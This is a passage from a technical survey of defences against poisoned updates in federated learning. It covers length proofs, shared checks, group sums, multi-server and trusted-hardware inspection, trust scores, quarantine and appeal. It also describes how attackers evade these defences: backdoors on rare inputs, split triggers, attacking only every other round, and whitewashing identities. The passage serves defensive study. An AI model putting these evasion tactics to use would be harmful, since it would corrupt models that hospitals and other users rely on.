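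The limit is therefore most useful against a lone attacker who relies on sending a large update. In one test, the coordinator picked 30 participants per round to train a digit classifier. A single attacker made the model read 7s as 1s after one round by multiplying its update by 30. A limit on update length stopped this attack and three variants designed to stay within it.

An attacker who takes part in every round can still insert a backdoor for rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues limited the length of each update to 1.5 times the median length that participants reported. The attack on ordinary 7s then succeeded less than 10% of the time, but an attack on 7s written in the European style reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds. Honest participants have few such 7s, so their updates do little to correct the error. Adding a small pattern of pixels to ordinary pictures had a similar effect,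 because it made them rare too.

Lycklama and colleagues consider an attacker unlikely to take part in many rounds when a coordinator draws participants at random from hundreds of thousands of phones. Their reasoning gives little assurance to a hospital federation, where a hostile hospital may take part in every round.

The proofs also require a lot of computation. The table gives results for an image classifier with 273,000 weights and 48 participants. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the times for the two full checks.

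| Check | Time per round | Traffic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation only | 21 s | 1× | 86% |
| Largest change, all weights | 2,216 s | 24× | 85% |
| Largest change, random sample of weights | 131 s | 24× | 85% |
| Ordinary length | 2,250 s | 36× | 85% |
| Ordinary length, compressed update | 208 s | 5× | 82% |

Sampling works because the coordinator chooses which weights to check after participants have committed to their updates. If a harmful update exceeds the limit in at least 0.5% of its weights, about 3,700 random checks have only a 1 in 100 million chance of missing it. But an update that exceeds the limit in a single weight would escape detection almost 99% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues can't rule out such an attack, though they expect it to be very difficult. Sampling doesn't work for checking the ordinary length, since one unchecked number could make the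 sum of squares wrap around.

Nijsse and colleagues mention two related systems, ACORN and Armadillo. ACORN also proves limits on an update's Euclidean length and its largest single change. Armadillo examines the trade-off between privacy and usefulness when the coordinator is malicious.

### Checks by the other participants

EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) can enforce more than a length limit. It splits each update into shares and gives each participant one share.

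Suppose a participant wants to hide the number 5. It picks a random slope, say 3, and gives three recipients the values of the line $5 + 3x$ at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$, which are 8, 11 and 14. A recipient can't work out the starting value from one point, because lines with any starting value pass through it, but two points determine the line. If another participant hides a 2 on the line $2 + x$, the recipients get 3, 4 and 5. Each recipient adds its two shares, and the results, 11, 15 and 19, lie on the line $7 + 4x$. The coordinator can therefore recover the sum, 7, without learning the 5 or the 2.

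EIFFeL uses curves that take more points to determine, so that a group of hostile participants can't pool their shares and reconstruct someone's update. A round works like this:

1. The coordinator publishes the check that updates must pass.
2. Each participant splits its update into shares, along with a proof that the update passes.
3. The other participants test their shares of the proof and publish the results.
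4. The coordinator combines the results to determine which updates passed. Error correction gives it the right answer even if some participants publish false results.
5. The participants add up their shares of the updates that passed, and the coordinator recovers the sum.

If the coordinator wrongly marks an update as failed, its sender can use the published results to prove that it passed, and the honest participants stop the round. The coordinator can remove a bad update and continue with the others, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider essential because an attacker could otherwise stop the training by sending one malformed update per round. RoFL also removes overlong updates, but if the masks don't cancel, its coordinator has to abandon the round and try again with other participants.

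The protocol requires that fewer than $\lfloor (n-1)/3 \rfloor$ of the $n$ participants be malicious. It therefore tolerates up to two malicious hospitals out of ten, or 32 malicious participants out of 100.

The check can be any calculation on a single update that the coordinator can express as additions and multiplications with public settings. This includes tests similar to Zeno, but not the median or Krum, which compare updates with one another. The coordinator can choose the settings using a small, clean, public dataset, so the problem of unrepresentative test data remains. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define an honest participant as one whose update passes the check. Their guarantee that every honest update counts therefore doesn't cover a hospital that acts in good faith but fails the check because its patients are unusual.

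With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a digit classifier in 2.4 seconds per round and reached the same accuracy as training without an attack. If the malicious fraction stays the same, doubling the number of participants quadruples each participant's work, because there are more shares to check and each check is harder. The work also grows in proportion to the length of the update, and the speed tests used updates of only 1,000 numbers by default. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest compressing larger updates first.

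### Checking the sums of small groups

A coordinator can avoid proofs by running secure aggregation separately in several small groups and checking each group's sum. If the groups overlap, the pattern of bad sums can identify the attacker. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, illustrate this with five participants in three groups:

| | Participants |
|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1, 3, 4 |
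| Group 2 | 2, 4, 5 |
| Group 3 | 1, 4, 5 |

If only group 1 has a bad sum, the attacker is participant 3, because participants 1 and 4 also belong to group 3. If all three sums are bad, participant 4 could be responsible, but so could participants 1 and 2 together. More groups would resolve such cases but would also reveal more about the updates.

The coordinator can't calculate any single update from these three groups' sums, but it can still learn the difference between the updates of participants 3 and 5 by subtracting group 3's sum from group 1's.

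Repeating the test with new groups each round exposes more, because late in training a participant's model hardly changes between rounds. Suppose A, B and C have the values 3, 5 and 4 throughout. If the coordinator sees A + B = 8 in one round, B + C = 9 in the next and A + C = 7 in a third, it can calculate that A is (8 + 7 − 9)/2 = 3. Xhemrishi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave the design of safe groups for future work.

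Their own method needs several rounds to work well. The coordinator tests each group's combined model on separate test data and compares it with other groups in the same round and in neighbouring rounds. Members of the better group gain a point, and members of the worse group lose one. A clustering step then separates suspects from the rest by total score.

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested this with 15 participants, who held uneven shares of small photographs (CIFAR-10) or images of skin lesions (ISIC2019). Some were attackers, who shifted every label in their data by one. The table compares the F1 scores of the group method and a simple similarity check that reads individual updates. The score is 1 if the coordinator flags every attacker and nobody else.

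| Attackers | Photographs, groups | Photographs, individual | Skin lesions, groups | Skin lesions, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

The group method often did better than a check that reads every update, which is impressive, though that check was basic. Results varied widely between runs, especially in the photograph experiments with one attacker. Shifting every label also clearly damages a group's accuracy. A backdoor that left accuracy intact would presumably not lower its group's score.

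In CQSA, the coordinator randomly divides participants into separate groups of, for example, four or five and applies a rule such as Krum or the median to the groups' sums. The method is not meant to identify the attacker. Nath and Kasyap designed it for a quantum form of secure aggregation and tested it only in simulation, but the grouping would also work with ordinary masks.

Rejecting a group of five that contains one attacker also discards four honest updates. If 15% of participants are hostile, about 56% of random groups of five contain at least one attacker, since $1 - 0.85^5 \approx 0.56$. A robust rule that needs a majority of clean groups could then fail. Drawing new groups every round makes it harder for attackers to plan together, but it creates the privacy risk that Xhemrishi and colleagues describe.

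### Several servers instead of one

Wang and colleagues divide the coordinator's job among at least three servers. Their system, MUDGUARD, is meant to work even if most participants are malicious, as long as most of the servers are not:

1. Each participant reduces every number in its update to a plus or minus sign and splits the signs into random shares, one for each server.
2. The servers jointly measure how similar each pair of updates is, without reconstructing any of them. If two updates have $d$ signs each and differ in $p$ places, their cosine similarity is $1 - 2p/d$.
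3. They cluster participants whose updates show similar patterns.
4. They combine the updates within each cluster and return the result only to that cluster's members.

The last step avoids the usual problem with a hostile majority because the servers never decide which cluster is honest. But the federation ends up with several models, and it still needs outside information to choose one for release.

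In a test on handwritten digits, 60 of 100 participants were malicious. The honest participants' model was 95.2 to 97.9% accurate, depending on the attack, compared with 97.7% when only honest participants trained. Targeted attacks succeeded at most 2.3% of the time. The most successful attack trained the model to classify unusual handwritten 7s as 1s, much like the attack with rare 7s that got past RoFL. With 90 malicious participants, it succeeded 9.3% of the time, above the 0 to 5% in Wang and colleagues' summary.

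For a larger image classifier, a round took 48 seconds and used 5.9 gigabytes of traffic, compared with 24 seconds and 0.76 gigabytes for ordinary federated learning. The extra 24 seconds is much less than RoFL's proofs add, though the experiments used different models and machines.

The main obstacle is finding independent servers. If one company runs all three, it can combine the shares and read every update. According to Lycklama and colleagues, organisations have struggled to set up such arrangements, even with an outside non-profit as the second operator. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call them unrealistic for a company that trains on its own users' data, because an independent party would have to do as much work as the company. A hospital consortium seems better placed, since three of its members could each run a server.

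### Inspection inside trusted hardware

The coordinator could instead run the checks in a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected processor area that Sentinel uses on participants' machines. Before sending its update, each participant would verify signed evidence of which program was running there, then encrypt the update so that only that program could read it. The program would decrypt and check the updates, combine the ones that pass, and release only the result.

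A program running in protected memory can apply any content check, including Krum and tests on held-out data, because it works with the actual numbers. It should also be much faster than proofs or shares, provided the updates fit in that memory. But the program has to limit what it releases. If it published the combined model after each admission, the coordinator could subtract one version from the next and recover individual updates.

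Participants have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the checking program. Physical access is a weak point, as with Sentinel, and here the coordinator's operator, from whom the participants want to hide their updates, may be able to open the machine. Putting the machine in an independent data centre would reduce this risk.

### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What the coordinator learns | Attacks it can stop | Participant's extra work | Whom everyone must trust |
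|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length proofs (RoFL) | the sum, and whether each update is within the limit | oversized updates | 154 to 157 seconds of proving for 262,000 weights on a fast machine, or 9 with sampling | the coordinator to enforce the limit, but not with the updates |
| Shared checks (EIFFeL) | the sum, and which updates passed | whatever the chosen check detects | testing shares from every other participant | more than two thirds of the participants |
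| Group sums | the sum for each group | attacks that visibly change a group's result | a masked update for each of its groups | the coordinator to choose groups that don't expose anyone |
| Several servers (MUDGUARD) | which updates are similar | attacks whose updates differ from honest ones | splitting the update into shares and verifying the result | most of the servers |
| Trusted hardware | whatever the program releases | whatever the chosen check detects | verifying the program and encrypting the update | the manufacturer, the program and whoever guards the machine |

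For a phone federation with one operator, length proofs are the most natural choice if the model is small, because they need no second operator and stop the easiest attacks. A small hospital federation could consider EIFFeL or several servers, since it has few members, who know one another and can run their own machines. Group sums need fewer resources, but with only ten hospitals it is hard to form groups that make an attacker identifiable without exposing any hospital's update.

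### Identity checks still work

Checks on who sent an update still work under secure aggregation. The participant who sends a masked update can present a credential, sign the message and state the round and the base model's hash. TBFL could record a digest of the masked file just as it records one of a readable update, though the digest would give no information about the numbers under the mask. Proofs about training data also work, because they concern the data and not the update, and participants can still vote on the combined model.

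Secure aggregation needs identity checks to protect privacy. Suppose a dishonest coordinator invents nine participants and adds them to a round with one real hospital. It knows the nine invented updates, so it can subtract them from the sum and read the hospital's update. EIFFeL therefore requires participants to register their identities publicly, so that the coordinator can't invent as many participants as it likes.

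Identity checks alone don't stop insiders. A median protected TBFL from them, but under secure aggregation the coordinator can't compute that median without additional techniques. Requiring proof that each update's length is within a limit would be a poor substitute, because updates trained on reversed labels can be of ordinary length.

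## Accepting, down-weighting, quarantining and readmitting

The coordinator has to decide what to do with each update, and sometimes with the participant that sent it, based on checks that give different kinds of results. A signature check either passes or fails, but a held-out test gives a score, and an update from an honest hospital with unusual patients may get the same score as an attacker's.

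### Decisions about updates and participants

| Action | This update | Later updates from the same participant | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject an update | the coordinator discards it | the coordinator judges them as usual | immediately |
| Quarantine an update | the coordinator keeps it for study at zero weight | the coordinator judges them as usual | the coordinator admits or discards it |
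| Quarantine a participant | zero weight | the coordinator receives and may test them, at zero weight | the participant meets the conditions for return |
| Revoke a participant | zero weight | the coordinator refuses them untested | only a new authorisation ends it |

Rejection is appropriate when a fault reveals little about the sender, such as a file damaged in transit. Quarantining an update preserves the evidence, but if the review takes three rounds, the update is three model versions out of date by the time the coordinator clears it.

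Quarantining a participant gives the coordinator more information than revoking its access, because the participant keeps training and submitting updates, which the coordinator can test without risk to the shared model. Revocation ends those submissions, so it suits a stolen key or an expelled member better than a few odd updates. None of these actions undoes the effects of the participant's earlier updates on the model, which must be removed separately.

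The participant registry records the outcome as a trust status. A new participant becomes trusted after enough good rounds, a trusted one can go into quarantine, and a quarantined one either returns or loses its authorisation.

### Why some checks must decide alone

Suppose a coordinator marks each update from 0 to 1 for identity, fairness, stability and similarity to other updates, then adds the marks using weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25. A forged update that gets 0 for identity and 1 for everything else scores 0.65. An honest but unusual update with marks of 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.62, so any cut-off that admits it also admits the forgery.

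The coordinator makes some checks mandatory, so that failing any one of them excludes the update whatever its other results. Signatures, training-round numbers and base-model hashes are good candidates because each is either correct or incorrect. An update's distance from other updates is a matter of degree, so it should contribute to a score instead.

### How Governance-Aware Federated Learning decides

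Janardhan and colleagues combine both kinds of check in Governance-Aware Federated Learning (GAFL). Each participant sends its update with a signed report on its own fairness and stability. A verifier trusted by the coordinator checks the signature, round number, policy version, timestamp, nonce and update hash, and recalculates the reported values on its own validation data. The update is ineligible if any of these checks fails or if a reported value differs from the recalculated one by more than 0.0241.

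The verifier then gives participant $i$ four scores between 0 and 1:

- Compliance, $C_i$, measures whether the participant follows the federation's policy.
- Fairness, $F_i$, is 1 minus the difference between two groups in how often the model gives them the favourable prediction.
- Consistency, $E_i$, measures whether the input variables influence the model in the same order of importance as in the previous round.
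- Anomaly risk, $A_i$, measures how unusual the update is. Here a high score is bad.

To calculate the anomaly risk, the coordinator takes the coordinate-wise median of the round's updates and measures each update's distance $d_i$ from it. It then computes

$$u_i = \frac{d_i - \operatorname{median}(d)}{1.4826 \,\operatorname{MAD}(d)}, \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u_i}}$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a distance and the median distance. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

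If five updates have distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1. The update at 1.0 gets a risk of 0.5, the one at 1.1 gets 0.66 and the one at 2.0 gets 0.999. GAFL flags updates with a risk of 0.95 or more. Janardhan and colleagues set this threshold so that about 5% of updates would exceed it in calibration rounds without attackers.

The four scores make up the round's quality score, $Q_i$:

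$$Q_i = 0.35\, C_i + 0.25\, F_i + 0.15\, E_i + 0.25\,(1 - A_i)$$

The coordinator then blends this score with the participant's old trust to get its new trust, $T_i$:

$$T_i^{\text{new}} = \rho\, T_i^{\text{old}} + (1-\rho)\, Q_i$$

The memory factor $\rho$ determines how much the past counts. New participants start at 0.5, and a mandatory failure sets $Q_i$ to zero for that round. With an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.8, a newcomer that fails its first round and then scores 0.9 twice has the following record:

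| Round | Calculation | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory failure | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.40 |
| Score of 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Score of 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.58 |

The prototype used a $\rho$ of 0.7, so its trust scores move faster. The same three rounds would give 0.35, 0.52 and 0.63.

An eligible update gets a weight proportional to

$$n_i\,(0.05 + 0.95\, T_i)$$

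where $n_i$ is the participant's number of records. The 0.05 keeps an accepted update from losing all its weight because of a low trust score. A fairness or consistency score below its threshold, or a single anomaly, leads to a warning and less influence. Two consecutive anomalies or one mandatory failure lead to quarantine. After a mandatory failure, the quarantine covers only that round's update, so a participant that fails round 10 and passes round 11 counts again, with less trust.

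### What GAFL caught, and whom it penalised

Janardhan and colleagues tested GAFL with ten simulated participants on Adult Income, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared the rates of favourable predictions for women and men. They trained for 25 rounds and repeated the training with five random seeds.

In each of the first three scenarios in the table, two participants misbehaved. They reversed and tripled their updates, used an outdated policy version with an invalid signature, or inflated their reported scores. The mixed scenario had one participant of each kind and one with biased data. The percentages are the share of these participants that the system down-weighted or quarantined in the final round.

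| Method | Malicious update | Policy violation | False report | Mixed | Processing time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.82 ms |
| Averaging with an anomaly filter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 4.05 ms |
| GAFL without independent verification | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 4.45 ms |
| Full GAFL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 173.67 ms |

Full GAFL quarantined all 250 false reports because it verified them independently. The version that accepted participants' reports without checking them caught none. A false value within the tolerance would pass, but the participant would gain nothing because the trust formula uses the verifier's value. Recalculating fairness and consistency took about 98% of the processing time. The delay of 174 milliseconds was small, but the model was a simple logistic regression, and a large network would take longer to test.

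The 100% figures are less impressive because GAFL also intervened against honest participants in 99.76% of cases when their data was evenly distributed. A warning that nearly every participant receives can't help the coordinator find the bad ones. The policy allowed a difference of 0.10 between women and men, but the model trained by honest participants had a difference of 0.175, so nearly everyone broke the rule. Raising the limit to 0.15 lowered the intervention rate only to 98.80%.

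Quarantine separated honest and malicious participants better, cutting each malicious participant's average weight from 10% to 0.37%. Trust scores alone could not have done this, because their final values, 0.74 for honest participants and 0.35 for malicious ones, would still give each attacker a weight of about 5.6%. The 0.37% is roughly the average if an attacker has almost full weight in the first round and none in the other 24. It keeps its first-round weight because the rule waits for a second consecutive anomaly before quarantining it. An attacker could therefore avoid quarantine by sending a harmful update only every other round.

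The test also doesn't show that GAFL protects the model. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 84.07% under the malicious updates and GAFL reached 84.04%, so the attack did no visible harm.

Uneven data caused more serious mistakes. Of 50 final-round decisions about honest participants, 15 were quarantines and 26 were weight reductions for unfairness. Eleven of the quarantines came from a mismatch between the reported and recalculated values, presumably because an honest participant's software can get a slightly different result from the verifier's. A check with a tolerance can therefore fail honest participants, so it is a poor choice for a mandatory check unless the tolerance is generous.

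The other four quarantines followed repeated anomalies. GAFL flagged 9.68% of honest updates in this setting. If flags fell at random, two in a row would occur about 1% of the time, but the observed rate was four out of 50, or 8%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the same unusual participants are flagged repeatedly, so waiting for a second anomaly protects them very little.

Participants that broke the policy in all 25 rounds ended with a reported trust of 0.479, although under the rules, scoring zero every time should have left them with almost none. The formula gives about 0.48 if a violation sets only the compliance score to zero and the other scores still count. If the prototype worked that way, a participant could break the policy for 25 rounds and return with almost as much trust as a newcomer.

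### Reduced weight still lets an attacker in

Down-weighting is a reasonable response to doubt, because an honest participant who is wrongly suspected loses only part of its influence. But a hostile participant also keeps some influence. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust, which weights updates by their similarity to one the coordinator computes from clean data. All ten participants had positive trust scores in every round. The scores averaged 0.38 to 0.43 for honest participants and 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious ones.

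Down-weighting was enough against flipped labels. With an attacker share of 30%, it cut the attack's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8%. The backdoor's success rate fell only modestly, because the poisoned updates still entered the average, though with less weight. An attacker that takes part every round can make up for the lower weight, so a coordinator that has good evidence of a backdoor should use quarantine instead.

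### Asking for more evidence

A coordinator that is unsure about an update can also ask the participant for more evidence. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (Puppala, 2026) describes a system for devices that owners add to their vehicles, such as diagnostic plugs. "Zero trust" means that the system checks a device at every request, even if it has passed before. The devices jointly train a model that predicts faults and detects intrusions, and also request their own software updates.

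The coordinator examines a model update's size and direction, its effect on validation data, the device's attestation and the device's history. An update has to pass all the mandatory security checks. The coordinator then combines the other evidence into a score:

- Above 0.62, it accepts the update.
- Between 0.45 and 0.62, it reduces the update's weight. If the device is also requesting new software, it has to pass a challenge first.
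- Below 0.45, it rejects the update.

Before quarantining a device, the system can challenge it by requiring fresh attestation, more data or human review. Puppala added this step because honest devices can change abruptly. In a heatwave, for example, temperatures and voltages shift in many vehicles at once.

In simulated rounds without attackers, the coordinator accepted 91.4% of model updates, down-weighted 6.1% and rejected 2.5%. When 20% of participants were compromised, it accepted 18.7% of the updates from compromised participants and 88.9% of those from honest ones, so about 5% of the accepted updates came from attackers. The system also wrongly quarantined 2.6% of normal requests for new software, but that figure doesn't measure how often the coordinator misjudges model updates.

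These results are weak evidence about real vehicles because they all come from artificial data, and Puppala chose the thresholds to keep false quarantines below 3% on data from the same simulation. Puppala also does not report how many challenged devices cleared themselves. In the data, 20% of cases fell into the challenge category, far too many for people to review, so most challenges would have to be automatic.

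### Penalties that accumulate

GAFL's trust score has a floor of zero, so a participant with a hundred bad rounds can recover almost as fast as one with ten. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, use a penalty with no upper limit. In each round, the coordinator sorts the submitted models into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. It then changes each participant's penalty $\pi$:

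$$\pi \leftarrow \begin{cases} \pi + p & \text{if the update is in the suspicious cluster} \\ \max(0,\, \pi - r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any participant with a penalty above zero has no influence on the model, even if its latest update looks normal. The coordinator can also permanently ban participants whose penalty passes a limit.

The record helps when random selection draws more attackers than honest participants, because the smaller cluster is then the honest one. Attackers penalized in earlier rounds stay out even if the clustering misclassifies them in the current round. If 40 of 100 participants are malicious and the coordinator draws 20, attackers outnumber honest participants in about 10% of rounds. Syros and colleagues estimate a third, but their formula overstates the probability.

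Suppose $p = 3$ and $r = 1$. A participant flagged once misses that round and the next two, and counts again in the third clean round. If the coordinator flags it in more than a quarter of rounds, its penalty grows faster than clean rounds can reduce it. An honest hospital with unusual patients that gets flagged 40% of the time would gain an average of 0.6 penalty points per round and would, in effect, be permanently banned. Splitting every round into two clusters also means that somebody is always treated as suspicious, even when nobody is attacking.

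The clustering and penalties together worked well against attacks that the clustering could detect. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with 20% of participants malicious, they cut a backdoor's success rate from 96.6% to 0.1% when attackers poisoned 2.5% of their data. When attackers poisoned only 1.25%, the backdoor succeeded 91.3% of the time. Their updates were too similar to honest ones for the clustering to separate, so the penalties didn't single out the attackers.

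Full DROP also retrains the shared model using artificial examples. This reduced the subtler backdoor's success rate to 1.3%, but accuracy fell from about 88% to 76%. When the participants' photographs were unevenly distributed, the backdoor still succeeded 81 to 93% of the time.

### Expulsion by quota and suspension by the clock

Permanent removal does the most damage when the evidence against a participant is weak. *Exploration and Exploitation in Federated Learning to Exclude Clients with Poisoned Data* (Tabatabai, Mohammed and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that expels a fixed 20% of participants at every stage of training. It removes the participants whose predictions least resemble those of their group's shared model.

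In the experiment that Tabatabai and colleagues describe in detail, 160 of 400 participants had poisoned data. The algorithm eventually expelled all 160. Their summary gives a total of 290 expulsions, including 130 participants with clean data. Their stage-by-stage figures add up to 311 expulsions, including 151 participants with clean data, apparently because the summary leaves out the last stage. By the stage-by-stage figures, the algorithm removed 63% of the honest participants.

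Of the first 80 participants the method expelled, 56 had clean data. Choosing 80 at random would have removed about 48 clean participants, so the first stage did worse than chance. Each participant held only two kinds of handwritten character, and the models had barely trained, so an honest participant could easily disagree with the group. By the last stage, only one poisoned participant remained, but the method removed 20 clean ones along with it to meet its quota.

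Tabatabai and colleagues argue that the expelled clean participants had poorer data than those who stayed. The final model was more accurate than one trained by ordinary federated learning, but their method also chose the best of several network designs, which could explain some of the improvement. A quarantine would have let the coordinator correct the early mistakes once the models had improved.

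Temporary suspension limits the harm of wrongly excluding a participant. *FairEquityFL* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) suspends participants that took part in several rounds in which the shared model's accuracy fell sharply or its loss stopped improving as it should. They return automatically after a set number of rounds. In simulation, the software suspended the participants that met this rule, but Islam and colleagues acknowledge that further research is needed to establish whether those participants are malicious.

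Automatic return guarantees that a wrongly suspended vehicle gets back in, but it also readmits an attacker who waits. It seems suitable for faults that tend to clear up by themselves. For suspected attacks, the coordinator needs some evidence that the cause is gone before readmitting the vehicle.

### New participants and new names

A coordinator has to give newcomers some level of trust before it knows anything about them. GAFL starts them at 0.5. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) starts them at the maximum of 1. After a bad round, its coordinator lowers the reputation of everyone who took part, including those who were honest, and later good rounds slowly restore it.

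Generous starting trust rewards participants that abandon a bad record and rejoin under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. In GAFL's test, malicious participants ended with a trust of 0.35, so rejoining with a new identity at 0.5 would have raised their trust and cleared their record of anomalies.

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) removes this incentive by starting newcomers at zero and resetting negative reputations to zero at the end of each training period, so nobody is worse off than a newcomer. Starting at zero also makes it unattractive to create many Sybil identities. The drawback is that honest newcomers have to contribute for a while before they have much influence.

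A federation of hospitals can avoid this trade-off if its registry links trust status to a hospital's licence instead of its key. A hospital that registers a new key then keeps its old record, so the coordinator can give real newcomers a moderate weight without rewarding whitewashing. Anonymous phones have no licence, so a low starting weight is probably better for them.

### Attackers that build trust first

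*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) points out that an attacker may behave well to gain trust and attack later, and that participants who grade one another can collude. The trust formula makes it easy to calculate how much a good record is worth to such an attacker. Suppose its trust has reached 0.9 and every later round scores zero:

| Memory factor | Trust after one bad round | Bad rounds until trust is below 0.5 | Good rounds to climb from 0 back to 0.5 |
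|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 6 | 8 |

A longer memory makes it harder to regain trust, but it also protects an attacker who has already earned trust for longer. Both effects appear in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), which uses a factor of 0.9. Attackers began reversing their updates in round 10, and the system needed 15 to 20 rounds to identify them. Some later regained part of their reputation by sending honest updates for a while, but the long memory slowed their recovery.

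The coordinator can instead let trust fall quickly and rise slowly. With a factor of 0.5 for falls and 0.9 for rises, one score of zero would cut a trust of 0.9 to 0.45, and a participant that then scored 0.9 every round would need 15 rounds to get back to 0.8. An honest hospital with one bad round would face the same penalty, so this rule needs an accurate detector.

A participant's record is only as reliable as the detector that produces it. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) simulated reputations from the error rates of several defences. When data was uneven, one scheme left malicious participants with reputations of up to about 0.85. The simulation drew each error at random, so it may underestimate the harm to honest participants whom a detector flags repeatedly. A high trust score should never exempt an update from the checks, and a cap on weight limits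 the damage a trusted attacker can do in the first round it attacks.

### Appeal and return

When attackers are rare, most quarantined participants may be honest, so the system needs a way to readmit them. A simple rule would be to readmit a participant after ten rounds in a row without a flag. But if the detector wrongly flags an honest hospital in 5% of rounds, the hospital has only a 60% chance of passing all ten. An honest hospital with unusual patients that is flagged in 40% of rounds has a 0.6% chance. An attacker can pass by sending honest updates for ten rounds, then attack again.

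Requiring an explanation as well as good behaviour makes more sense. A hospital that finds reversed labels can correct them, have its program checked again and submit updates that the coordinator tests at zero weight. If a hospital's updates are unusual because of its patients, the coordinator can compare results for that group of patients with an outside dataset or ask another specialist hospital to test the updates. A returning participant could start at a low weight so a wrong decision does less damage.

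Both sides of an appeal need to know why the coordinator acted. GAFL logs the scores, the decision, the policy version and the change in trust for every update, in a record that reveals later tampering. Puppala's system keeps a similar record of each access decision, including the rule behind it. Detailed reasons also help an attacker adjust its next update, so a coordinator might tell the participant which type of check failed and show the exact scores only to a reviewer.

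Puppala notes that the organisations must also agree on who may approve a quarantine and who reviews false positives. The coordinator's operator should probably not be the only reviewer, particularly if the members compete with one another. Neither Puppala nor Janardhan and colleagues tested an appeal process, so there is no evidence of how many wrongful quarantines appeals would correct.

### Four submissions in one round

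Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and the coordinator can read their updates. It uses GAFL's scores with a memory factor of 0.8. In round 41, it receives four submissions that need attention:

| | Children's hospital | Slow hospital | Quarantined hospital | Sender claiming to be hospital D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | valid | valid | valid | invalid |
| Trust status | trusted | trusted | quarantined | not checked |
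| Base model | current | three versions old | current | not checked |
| Training program | approved | not checked | approved | not checked |
| Content | anomaly risk of 0.97, first flag | not tested | anomaly risk of 0.50, reduces the loss | not tested |
| Decision on the update | accept at half weight | reject | quarantine | reject |
| Effect on the participant | one flag on record | none | one clean round on record | none for hospital D |

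The children's hospital passes every mandatory check, so its high anomaly risk justifies only caution. Suppose its trust was 0.80 and its other scores are 1 for compliance, 0.9 for fairness and 0.95 for consistency. Its quality score is then 0.725 and its trust falls only to 0.785, which lowers its weight by less than 2%. The coordinator therefore has to apply the half weight as a separate rule. If the hospital's next update is also unusual, GAFL would quarantine the hospital. A challenge would be fairer, and the coordinator could use it to test the update on children's records.

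The slow hospital trained from version 38, and its record correctly lists that version. The coordinator rejects the update and sends the hospital the current model. GAFL would count the stale update as a mandatory failure and cut the hospital's trust from 0.80 to 0.64, which seems too harsh a penalty for having a slow computer. A federation that accepts late updates could instead admit this one at a quarter of its normal weight, using the discount $1/(1+\tau)$ with $\tau = 3$.

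The quarantined hospital's update looks good in every test, but the coordinator still gives it no weight, because otherwise an attacker could end its quarantine whenever it wanted by sending one normal-looking update. The coordinator saves the test results for the hospital's review.

The last submission names hospital D as its sender, but the signature doesn't match D's key. The coordinator rejects it without running the other checks, and asks D through a separate channel whether something is wrong with its software. The coordinator doesn't lower its trust in D, because anyone can put D's name on a message. GAFL scores an identity failure as zero, which is safe only if the coordinator knows from an authenticated connection who sent the message. Otherwise, an outsider could get any hospital quarantined by sending forgeries in its name.

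## Publishing the combined model and undoing an admission

The coordinator combines the updates admitted in a round into a new model. It has to test this model too, because updates that pass every check can still produce a bad model when combined.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture as a bird if its bird score exceeds 1, and pictures of cars normally score 0. After averaging, one attacker's update adds 0.6 to the score of any picture with a mark in the left corner, and another attacker's update adds 0.6 for a mark in the right corner. A car with one mark scores 0.6 and is still labelled a car, so neither update creates a backdoor on its own. A car with both marks scores 1.2 and is labelled a bird. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) notes a known attack that works in a similar way. Several participants each submit an update with part of a trigger, and the combined model responds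 to the whole trigger.

Honest updates can also combine badly, like the two adapters that each produced a change of +1 but averaged to no change at all.

### Candidate, working and released models

Each round produces a candidate model. If the coordinator accepts it, it becomes the working model, which participants train from in the next round. The released model is the version that users get, and most working models are never released.

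If a coordinator wrongly discards a candidate, it loses one round of work, and if it accepts a slightly bad one, later rounds may repair it. But a bad release affects everyone who relies on it, and the next training round doesn't fix the copies already in use. The release check can therefore be slower and stricter than the candidate check, which has to run every round.

### Letting participants vote on the candidate

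BaFFLe checks candidates with data that the coordinator doesn't have. A round goes like this:

1. The coordinator picks ten participants at random as validators and sends each of them the candidate and about 20 earlier accepted models.
2. Each validator runs all the models on its own data. For every class, it measures how often a model misses members of the class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to the class.
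3. It calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, each change is a list of 20 numbers.
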